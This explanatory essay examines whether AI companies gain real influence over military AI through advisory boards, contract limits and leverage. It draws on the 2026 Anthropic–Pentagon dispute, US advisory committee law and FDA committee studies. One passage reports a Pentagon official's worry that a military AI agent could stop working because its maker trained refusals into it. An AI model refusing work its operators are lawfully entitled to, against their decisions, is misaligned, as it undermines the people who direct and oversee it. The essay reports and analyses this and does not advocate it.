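# Do advisory roles give AI companies real influence over military AI use?

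## Who advises on military AI, who decides, and what counts as influence

AI companies sell their products to armed forces and also advise them on how to use those products. Their executives sit on boards that advise defence ministries. Some companies run their own ethics boards, and many publish principles about the military work they will accept. In an interview on 26 February 2026 (CBS News, *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*), Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), said the military had invited Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to join its AI ethics board. In the same interview, he refused to write the limits Anthropic had asked for into its contract.

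Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. Michael replied that the law and Pentagon policy already barred both. He offered to acknowledge those rules in writing, and added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Anthropic had until the following afternoon to allow "all lawful purposes" or lose a contract worth $200 million. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined, and the Pentagon then blacklisted the company. A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), and an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon a month later (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

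### A voice and a veto

A place on an ethics board would have given Anthropic a chance to speak before somebody else decided. A written limit is closer to a veto, because a customer who crosses it breaks the contract, and the supplier can sue or withdraw. A supplier can also train the limit into the model so that it refuses the task. Michael was referring to this last case in Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) when he described an "extremely dangerous" situation in which a military AI agent stops working because of its maker's safeguards. He said the Pentagon's safeguards must override the company's.

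Neither side proposed that a company should rule on individual missions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A week later, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, described the two exceptions as "high-level usage areas", separate from operational decision-making. The dispute was therefore over a veto on two categories of use. Michael objected that one private company cannot control the rules of the US military. That objection is strong against a supplier who wants to steer operations but weaker against one who declines to sell a product for a given purpose, particularly when, as Amodei conceded, the customer is free to buy elsewhere.

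A contract term that appears to give an AI company a veto gives it only an advisory role if the customer alone judges when the limit applies. According to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, the Pentagon's last offer used some of the wording Anthropic had proposed, but the company thought the Pentagon could still set the restrictions aside when it saw a need.

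### From requirement to use

Most of the public record comes from the United States, where a military AI system passes through roughly five steps: requirement, contract, testing, fielding and operational use. Different people make the decisions at each step.

A requirement is a statement that the military needs something, backed by money. Senior officials and commands write it, and Congress funds it. The clearest recent example is the AI strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth named seven priority projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another to give three million staff access to commercial AI models. He also gave every military department and combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber)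 30 days to name at least three projects of its own.

At the contract step, acquisition officials choose a supplier and settle the terms. Michael has admitted that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025 "without a lot of specificity". Hegseth's strategy later addressed this by giving the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's usage policy. Many AI deals are also "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many oversight rules. Spending through such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute that campaigns for tighter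 oversight.

Test officials then judge whether the system works, and security officials decide whether it may connect to military networks. Hegseth listed both approvals among the "blockers" to remove. He told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central work on testing weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

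The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is largely responsible for fielding, the delivery of working systems to units. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves outsiders little time to comment on a particular version.

Commanders decide on operational use, within the law and the Pentagon's directives. They and their operators are generally supposed to check AI-suggested targets for themselves, though Toh and Ayoub warn that people may defer to the machine. The military is also deciding internally how much autonomy to allow, and is drafting procedures that vary with the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

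### Where advice enters

An advisory seat puts a company's executive or employee on a body that advises a defence ministry, and it mostly influences requirements. The Pentagon's main outside panel on technology is the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which absorbed the older Defense Innovation Board and Defense Science Board. The Pentagon filed the board's *Charter* (2026) on 25 February, the day before Michael's interview. CBS News did not identify the ethics board he mentioned, and the charter gives this one no ethics remit, so they may well be different bodies. Under the charter, the board answers "specific, written tasks" from the secretary, the deputy secretary or Michael's office, and may not advise on individual procurements. Its members can shape what the Pentagon wants and how it buys in general, but they have no part in deciding whether a given system passes its tests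 or is used in war.

In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels to help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology. The Army says they will take no part in its contracts with the private sector. Toh and Ayoub think the executives' advice could still lead the Army to adopt more of their companies' products.

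A company's own ethics board advises before the contract is signed, on whether to bid and what the usage policy should forbid. Once the product is running on a classified network, the board will have trouble finding out how it is used. A ministry's ethics board could in principle advise at any stage, but its influence depends on who created it and whether its opinions are binding.

Published principles have no force until somebody writes them into a rule or contract. Toh and Ayoub make this point about the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which are not legally binding but can become requirements in directives or contracts. The same holds for companies. Anthropic tried to turn its two limits into contract terms, but "any lawful use" wording rules that out. A supplier that accepts this wording can still publish its principles but loses the means to enforce them.

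### The rules of a federal advisory committee

Most outside panels of this kind in the US are federal advisory committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress, counted 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year. The Act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or manages a group that includes at least one person from outside the federal workforce.

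A committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter stating its task, and the charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, but the head of the agency normally picks the members. On the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, the secretary or deputy secretary approves up to 40 members, for terms of one to four years that must be renewed annually. The board had 33 members by June 2026, according to *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026). A Pentagon official calls the meetings, approves the agenda and may adjourn. Under the board's *General Guidance*, members cannot assign tasks to its staff.

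Conflict-of-interest rules depend on how a member is appointed. A "representative" speaks for an industry or another interest, and nobody reviews that person for conflicts. A "special government employee" must give the government their own best judgment and disclose financial interests, but can generally keep an outside job. The Pentagon does not use representatives unless a statute or the president requires it, according to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026). If the ethics board Michael had in mind works under these rules, Anthropic itself could not have sat on it. The Pentagon would have appointed a person, who would have owed their duty on the board to the government.

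Advisory committee meetings are open to the public by default, with 15 days' notice, and the committee must keep detailed minutes. An agency can close a meeting on any of ten grounds, and defence boards often have reason to. The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's three-day meeting in May 2026 was closed, as the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) shows.

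Federal officials make the final decision on a committee's recommendations and can ignore them. The Act requires a reply when a committee advises the president, but not when it advises the defence secretary. The reply is a report to Congress with proposals for action or reasons for inaction.

### Five tests of influence

Since an adviser cannot decide, influence has to show up in what the deciders do. Five questions help to find it.

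1. Did the advice come before the decision? Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" wording on 9 January 2026. Michael spoke of the ethics board seven weeks later. Whatever else Anthropic might have achieved there, its advice on that order would have come too late.
2. Did the text of a rule move the way the advisers urged? The operative words count. Michael's offer to acknowledge existing law would have added a reference to rules already in force and no new obligation.
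3. Did staff and money follow? Somebody has to apply a rule. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, reviewed its own guidelines for responsible AI and found, as Toh and Ayoub report, that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check compliance and relied on suppliers to monitor themselves.
4. Did anyone stop, delay or alter a system? This is the most direct evidence and the hardest to get, because the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret.
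5. Did the change outlast the leaders who adopted it? The Pentagon's 2020 principles do not appear in Hegseth's strategy, as Defense One (2026) noted in its coverage of the merged advisory board. Michael insists that staff still follow them. Both can be true, since a ministry can leave a rule on the books and put its effort elsewhere.

Passing one test means little without passing the others. Advice that arrives in time and changes a document's wording, but not budgets or systems, may amount to legitimation, making a plan more acceptable to the public, staff or allies without altering it.

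Even a case that passes all five leaves open what would have happened without the advice. This is a serious problem with defence boards, because the officials who receive the advice also choose the advisers and set the questions. Agreement between a board's report and a later decision is equally consistent with the board changing the officials' minds and with the officials picking people who already shared their view. Better evidence comes from cases where the board and the officials disagreed at the start, or where earlier documents show what the ministry had planned. The same question arises when a supplier refuses, because the customer may substitute a competitor's model and go ahead with the military use. Michael told CBS News on the day of his offer that he was already working on partnerships with other firms.

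### Speeding up and restraining

Advice can push a military to adopt AI faster or to hold back, and we can infer little about one kind of influence from evidence of the other. Toh and Ayoub describe a strong case of advice that sped up adoption. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advance US leadership in AI. More than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021. As for restraint, the Defense Innovation Unit took its responsible AI guidelines off its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

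Advice to move faster is likely to have more influence than advice to hold back, because it suits both the companies that sell AI and a ministry whose leadership has declared that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Some advice could have either effect. Better testing can delay a bad system, but it can also give commanders the confidence to use a good one. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, which might also have either slowed or encouraged their use, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

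Influence that speeds adoption is also easier to observe than influence that restrains use, because faster adoption produces budgets, offices and contracts that outsiders can count. Successful restraint may mean that nobody orders a strike or that engineers leave out a feature, and the record is often classified. Public evidence will therefore tend to understate restraint. If it shows no restraint in a particular case, that is some evidence that there was none, but weaker evidence than a documented refusal.

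## Theories of why advice changes decisions or only lends approval

Officials can ignore an advisory board, so a board that changes what they do must have given them something they lacked or threatened something they wanted to keep. Economists have focused on information and the consequences of losing a supplier, while sociologists have studied the approval a board provides. Most of these theories predate military AI and come from studies of markets, firms and civilian agencies, so anyone who applies them to a defence ministry has to argue that they hold there.

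### What an interested adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sets out the standard model of advice. An adviser knows a fact, called the state, that bears on a decision someone else must make without knowing it. The state might be the share of a ministry's image analysis that AI could usefully take over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the simplest version, every value is equally likely. The adviser sends a message that is free to send and that the decision-maker cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. The decision-maker then chooses an action, here the share to hand over.

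The decision-maker wants the action *a* to equal the state *s* and loses (*a* − *s*)². The adviser wants a slightly higher action, *s* + *b*, and loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)². Both people know *b*, the adviser's bias.

Exact, honest reports cannot last under these conditions. Suppose *b* is 0.05, so the adviser wants officials to act on a number 0.05 above the true one. If officials take reports at face value, an adviser who knows the answer is 0.30 will report 0.35. Officials who expect this will subtract 0.05, the adviser will add more, and the figures will soon mean nothing. Rough categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can last, because an adviser who exaggerates must move up a whole category, which may lead officials to overshoot even what the adviser wants.

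This also determines where the categories begin and end. Officials who are told a category choose its midpoint. An adviser whose information falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so the adviser's preferred action (the boundary plus *b*) must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it, as Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*.

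When *b* is 1/20, each category is 0.2 wider than the last. Three categories have widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cut points near 0.133 and 0.467, and officials choose 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. At the lower cut point the adviser wants 0.183, halfway between the officials' two lowest choices. A fourth category is impossible because the added widths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) would total 1.2, which is more than the whole range.

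Advice in only three rough categories still helps officials, reducing their average squared error from 0.083 with no advice to 0.016. If the bias doubles to 1/10, only two categories are possible, divided at 0.3, and the error rises to 0.031. At a bias of 1/4 or above, the adviser can convey nothing, and officials do as well by choosing 0.5 without asking. Less precise advice hurts the adviser too. Before learning the state, both sides would prefer the finest set of categories that the bias allows.

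A company that advises a ministry on its own product is biased towards a larger purchase than the ministry would choose if it knew everything. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006), who count salespeople among the experts with strong biases, note that cheap talk on a single question can inform only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large. That incentive may be too large for a supplier whose revenue depends on the answer. The same supplier can be informative on a question where it gains equally either way, such as which of two units should get its software first.

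The categories are also unequal. In the example, "high" covers more than half of all cases and "low" about an eighth, so officials learn little from a seller who recommends a large purchase and a good deal from one who advises against it. This holds only while officials are right about the direction of the bias. A company that sells itself partly on a reputation for safety may gain from recommending limits, so officials have reason to discount that advice as well.

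Much of what suppliers tell a ministry can in principle be checked, so it is not strictly cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk approach with models in which the decision-maker can verify information, so an expert can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A claim about how often a model misidentifies vehicles is closer to the second case if the ministry has staff who can test it, but no staff could test a claim about what war will look like in ten years. The Pentagon's cuts to its central testing work therefore make suppliers' technical advice harder to rely on, even if the suppliers have not changed.

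Laboratory evidence supports the general direction of the model but not its exact numbers. In the experiments that Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) review in *Truthful AI Advisors*, advisers convey less as their interests diverge from the decision-maker's, as the model predicts, but they often reveal more than a purely self-interested adviser would. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (2018) reports an experiment in which an expert recommended one of two actions and the decision-maker could also choose neither. Decision-makers partly discounted advice that suited a biased expert, but the advice still made them less likely to choose neither. A ministry might likewise doubt a supplier's preferred system and still be persuaded to buy something. In the same experiment, biased experts lied more when the decision-maker was unsure whether they were biased.

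That last result favours disclosure of interests, which US rules require of most outside members of Pentagon boards. But *Biased advice*, a study of lay people advised by someone with a conflict of interest, found that disclosure can hurt them when the advice is sound, because they still discount it. Adding an unbiased adviser made the largest difference to how well they did. Defence officials are not lay people, but the finding suggests checking whether a board has members with no stake in the market, as well as whether the others have disclosed their interests.

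The influence of advice also depends on what officials expect from it. Cheap-talk models always have a possible outcome in which officials expect nothing useful and ignore everything, so advisers have no reason to be careful. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, describes that expectation as self-fulfilling. However, *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes work showing that several rounds of discussion can convey more than a single message, which is some reason to expect more from a standing board than from a one-off report.

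### Leverage and the cost of replacing a supplier

A supplier may also influence a ministry because it can refuse the ministry's terms. How much influence this gives it depends on the ministry's alternatives. Suppose a supplier's model is worth 100 to the ministry, the next best model is worth 90, and switching would use up 5 of that. If the supplier leaves, the ministry ends up with 85, so it loses at most 15. It will accept a contract limit if it expects to lose less than 15 by doing so, and let the supplier go if it expects to lose more.

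The figure of 15 assumes that the rival accepts the terms the first supplier refused. If every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the ministry might have to fall back on its own older model, worth 40, and would then lose 65 instead of 15. If another company accepts the terms and its model is worth 97, the ministry loses 8. If the ministry has also built its systems so that it loses 1 instead of 5 when it changes models, its total loss is 4, and the supplier has almost no bargaining power left, even though its own model is no worse.

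| The ministry's best alternative | Its value | Switching cost | Cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model of its own | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| One rival agrees to the terms | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| A stronger rival agrees | 97 | 5 | 8 |
| The same, with easy switching | 97 | 1 | 4 |

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, recommend that ministries deliberately lower the switching cost. They propose that the state own the software that routes tasks, applies rules and logs decisions, that commercial models be interchangeable parts of that system, and that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier withdrew. Their paper is a conceptual argument written in response to the Anthropic dispute, and they did not build or test the design. They also identify a kind of influence that the arithmetic leaves out. Staff who work with one model every day may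 adapt their expectations to what it will and will not do, so the supplier's rules shape practice without any negotiation.

The arithmetic also leaves out that a ministry may accept a loss far above 15 to deter other suppliers from refusing. Nor does it count the supplier's own losses, and a threat to leave isn't credible if the company needs the contract to survive. Leverage over terms also doesn't guarantee control over use, because even at a loss of 65 the ministry could do the same thing, less well, with its older model. Later cases of companies that refused military work show that a replacement was often available.

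In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people dissatisfied with a firm or organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. He was describing customers and members, but a supplier unhappy with its customer has the same two options. For an AI company, an advisory seat is voice and withdrawal from a contract is exit.

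Hirschman saw voice (complaining) and exit (leaving) as linked. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could leave, but easy exit removes the people who would have complained. In the case that prompted Hirschman's thinking, Nigeria's railways performed badly without much public outcry because the angriest freight customers had moved to private lorries (Lowenstein 2025). Similarly, if the defence supplier with the strongest objections leaves, the ministry can be left with the companies that object least. This is the best argument for staying, but it is weak for a company that has made clear it will never leave, since officials can hear its objections without risking its departure.

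### Boards as a source of approval

Sociologists have paid more attention to what a board does for the organisation that sets it up. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold power in the American South. He described how the agency brought powerful local farming interests into its programmes to head off their opposition. He called this co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to protect itself.

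Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In the formal kind, outsiders publicly share responsibility for decisions but gain no power over them. In the informal kind, an organisation under pressure makes real concessions. In his account, farming interests won such concessions when the agency he studied shifted its agricultural policy towards them. An AI company with a seat on a defence board could be in either position. *Power Plays*, a later historical study of the same agency, re-examines Selznick's work and explains the agency's early growth by political conflict and "ruthless domination", which suggests that an alliance with outsiders is not always a bargain between the two sides.

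Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because the public, the law and their peers have come to regard these as proper. An organisation without them looks negligent, so a company may create a board even when it faces no threat. These structures need not do their stated work. Their examples include economic analyses that help a firm justify its plans to investors and customers, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", and here they mention defence contractors.

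Rules written to win general approval often fit badly with daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting practice differ from it. Goals become vague, managers leave the work to professionals, and nobody collects the data that would show whether the rule has any effect. Inspection threatens this arrangement, so the organisation keeps it light, and outsiders who have vouched for the organisation often prefer not to look either. People rely on good faith instead. Michael's appeal to "trust your military" in the talks with Anthropic was of this kind, though such appeals can also be sincere and justified.

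More recent work on AI companies disputes how much cynicism is involved. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) holds that publishing principles is not in itself "ethics washing", and that the test is whether companies regularly act on them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that AI developers often hold real ethical commitments, which institutions and professional roles then narrow or postpone. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that ethics reviewers keep their titles but lose authority as competition shortens review and leaders put speed first. Frimpong relied on company documents and public reports, which can show this pattern but not that competition caused it. If the argument is right, Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release would weaken review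 inside the Pentagon in the same way, even if no official decided to weaken it.

Regulatory capture is the opposite worry, that outsiders do change the public body but to their own advantage. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Meyer and Rowan described a related process in which powerful firms write their aims into public rules, as when car makers try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car and press governments to buy only their vehicles. A defence ministry is mainly a customer of AI companies, so capture here would mean that its requirements and buying rules come to match what suppliers want to sell. The companies need not break any conflict-of-interest rule, since general advice to buy more commercial AI helps every seller on the board.

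### When a promise made for approval begins to bind

Principles adopted to win approval can still affect what an organisation does, because critics can cite its public promises. The organisation has to keep up the appearance that the principles work. Meyer and Rowan noted that if it openly admits that its practice falls short, it loses the approval it wanted, and if it promises to reform later, its present arrangement looks illegitimate. They also wrote that staff who put on a show of commitment often commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", which may serve the organisation's aims better in the long run. They took no position on whether it usually does.

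A promise constrains a ministry more when its wording is specific enough to show a breach, when whoever cites it has some power (a court, a legislature, an ally, or staff the ministry cannot easily replace), and when dropping it publicly would hurt the ministry. The Defense Innovation Unit's responsible AI guidelines were specific enough for the unit to check itself against them, but the unit still took them down. Classification weakens the constraint further, because critics cannot cite a breach they don't know about.

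### What each theory predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about when boards appear, which advice officials follow and what happens when leaders change.

| Account | When boards appear | Which advice officials follow | After a change of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials lack knowledge that outsiders have, and their aims are close | Advice they can test, or that goes against the adviser's interest | Advisers convey less if the new leader's aims are further from theirs |
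| Leverage | A board matters little; officials listen to suppliers they cannot replace | Limits that cost less than switching | Little changes unless the alternatives change |
| Co-optation | After protest or another threat, with seats for those who could cause trouble | As much as it takes to keep support | The board fades if the threat has passed |
| Decoupling | When peers have boards and the public expects one | Wording and new offices, but not inspection | The documents may stay while practice follows the new leader |
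| Capture | When spending grows, with seats for firms that stand to gain | Advice that enlarges the market | Favourable rules survive, because the industry defends them |
| Binding promises | For any reason | Commitments that are public and specific | The new leader must keep the promise or pay to drop it |

Much of the evidence will fit several theories at once, as when officials follow a board's advice to buy AI faster. Advice that someone gives or follows against their own interests is more useful for telling the theories apart. Capture and decoupling do not easily explain why a company would recommend a limit on its own sales, or why a ministry would pay for inspectors it did not want.

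A change of leaders offers the best natural comparison, because the technology and the companies stay much the same while the aims of the people receiving advice shift. Suppose an adviser's bias is 1/20 relative to one defence secretary and 1/4 relative to the next. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can send three useful messages to the first secretary and none to the second, even with the same knowledge, so the second has good reason to appoint somebody else. A board purge after an election is therefore weak evidence that the old board was only for show. A better test is whether the rules and staff it recommended are still there two years later, and who fought to keep them.

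## What studies of other government advisory committees have found

Researchers can measure advisers' influence most directly when the advisers vote in public and officials then make a recorded decision on the same question. Defence boards rarely work that way, but the drug committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do. Before deciding on a new drug, the FDA may ask a panel of outside doctors and scientists to vote on whether the evidence supports approval. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

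### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the votes of the FDA's drug committees with what the agency later did, using the minutes of all 409 meetings the committees held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88%.

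Much of that agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored its advisers, because both the committees and the agency favour approval most of the time. In the 207 comparable votes on new drugs, committees favoured 147 and the FDA eventually approved 162. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still be expected to match in about 62% of cases. The actual rate was 88%, so the votes clearly predict the decisions, but the strength of that link should be judged by the difference between the two rates.

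The answer also depends on how long the researcher waits.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, 22 of the 30 disagreements involved drugs that the committee had voted for but the FDA had not yet approved. By November 2022, 20 of the 25 disagreements involved drugs that the FDA had approved after its committee voted against them.

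*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA went against its advisers 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more cautious than its advisers. The study followed each product for only a year, which explains its apparent conflict with Daval and colleagues' findings. Over the same period, their figures show almost the same proportion.

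Two in three drugs that an FDA advisory committee voted against were still unapproved in November 2022. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Some of the delay reflects new evidence. Six drugs lost a first vote and won a second, and the FDA then approved all six. But the FDA usually didn't call the committee back before approving a drug the committee had voted against. Advisers on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib voted to wait for trial results, and the FDA approved both before the results came in.

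The best-known refusal to follow advice was the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. Daval and colleagues cite the fallout as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without a good explanation. The publicity gave the committee some power even though it was overruled, and that publicity depended on the vote being public.

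### Agreement is weak evidence of influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants.

There is a little evidence on whether agencies choose advisers for their opinions. The FDA adds temporary members to its advisory committees. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* examined 88 meetings, in which temporary members cast about half the votes. If the agency were choosing them for their opinions, their votes should match its decisions more closely than those of permanent members. The majority vote of temporary members matched the FDA's decision in 87.5% of cases, and that of permanent members in 80.7%. This difference is in the expected direction, but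 with so few meetings it could easily be chance. The test would also miss such selection if the agency chose its permanent members for their opinions too.

It is harder to tell whether committees influence the FDA's decisions or only predict them. In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) found that drugs and medical devices considered from 1997 to 2006 were more likely to be approved, and were approved sooner after the meeting, when a larger share of members voted yes. The 2019 study likewise found that the FDA departed from its committees' advice more often when the committees were divided. Both results are consistent with committees influencing the FDA, but strong trial data would also produce a lopsided vote and a quick approval even if the committee had no influence.

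Lavertu, Walters and Weimer studied the committee that advises Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, on which treatments to cover, in *Scientific expertise and the balance of political interests*. Scientific experts' votes correlated with the coverage decisions, and guest experts seemed to matter most when the committee disagreed, which is when officials have most reason to seek extra information. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) built a statistical model of FDA committees from meeting transcripts and found that discussion made members' decisions significantly more accurate. These findings support the information theory of advice, in which a committee can know something that its individual members don't.

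The FDA also uses its committees to lend legitimacy to its decisions. It cited supportive votes when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children and when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug prescribed to prevent premature birth. An agency can learn from a vote and then cite it in a press release, so such publicity is evidence against influence only if the agency had decided before the vote.

### Officials choose when to ask

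The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while the rate at which it agreed with the committees stayed about the same. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of newly approved drugs in 2010 and 6% in 2021.

One literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, takes this as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Daval and colleagues also mention the resources needed to prepare meetings, the pandemic and greater reliance on internal reviews, and they could not determine which factor mattered most.

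An agency that consults a committee only when it expects a welcome answer can follow every vote and still take no advice it dislikes. The rate of agreement doesn't account for questions that officials never put to the committee. There are probably more of those now, because the committees meet less often. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, counted 38 meetings across all the FDA's committees in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the FDA's parent department had closed 79 of its 268 advisory committees and left another 23 inactive.

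### Advisers with money in the outcome

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) is the largest study of whether advisers vote for their own interests. It covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on that company's advisory boards and on no competitor's, the odds were almost five times as high. If members with no ties voted yes 60% of the time, these odds would correspond to about 69% for members with a financial interest only in that company and about 88% for members who sat only on its advisory boards.

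Drug committee members who had ties to both the company seeking approval and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. This is reassuring for drug committees, where approving one firm's product can take sales from another, but less so for defence boards. General advice to buy more AI helps every seller, so a member with shares in five AI companies has as much reason to support it as a member with shares in one.

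The finding is uncertain, because *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that the link between financial ties and votes for approval on FDA advisory committees was weak or even negative. Companies tend to hire the people who know a field best, and these specialists may be harder to impress. The study also did not find that conflicts of interest made the FDA more likely to depart from a committee's advice.

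Disclosure rules do not cover some ties to industry. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives to speak for the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the money came from the maker of the drug under review. They did not test whether these representatives voted differently. A defence board could have the same gap if a member owns no shares in AI companies but works for a think tank that those companies fund.

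### Who gets the seats

Outside health, researchers have mostly studied who sits on advisory committees, because few committees record votes that can be matched to decisions. The sociologist G. William Domhoff belongs to the power structure research school, which maps the links between companies, policy groups and government. *The Corporate Community, Nonprofit Organizations, and Federal Advisory Committees* (Domhoff, 2005) summarises work on committee membership by that school and by political scientists.

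Michael Useem's 1980 study found that executives who served on advisory committees in 1976 sat on more corporate boards and belonged to more policy-planning organisations than other executives. They were most common on committees for the Pentagon and the departments of state, commerce and the interior. Priest, Sylves and Scudder (1984) studied the 50 largest financial companies and the 150 largest others. The share with an executive on at least one committee fell from 72% in 1973 to 47.5% in 1977. The researchers suggested that new disclosure rules had put some executives off. If so, companies valued committee seats less once the public could see who held them.

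Moore and colleagues (2002) searched for the 1998 directors of 100 corporations and 109 nonprofit groups among the more than 37,000 people on federal committees. Most of the directors with seats advised the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or the communications regulator. The Pentagon's committee on defence trade, for example, included directors of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

Domhoff concludes that the committees probably matter because such senior executives give their time to them. It is reasonable to infer that the executives thought the committees mattered, but this doesn't show that officials followed their advice. Domhoff calls for case studies to find out whether they did.

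Balla and Wright (2001) studied appointments to a council that advises the Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water and concluded that interest groups get their people appointed to the committees that concern them. They think this helps the government learn what each group really wants. Domhoff is openly sceptical of that interpretation, but the evidence on appointments is consistent with both views, because officials can learn from an interest group and also give way to it.

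Karty (2002) tested for industry capture by comparing committees that met in public with committees that met behind closed doors. Between 1997 and 2000, 18% of members came from companies or trade associations and 58% from universities and research institutes, but the two groups sat on very different committees. The results supported the claim that industries had captured some committees, especially at the departments of commerce and agriculture. Karty warned that 1997 to 2000 was an unusual period. The method would also work poorly for defence boards, which close their meetings to protect secrets whether or not an industry has captured them.

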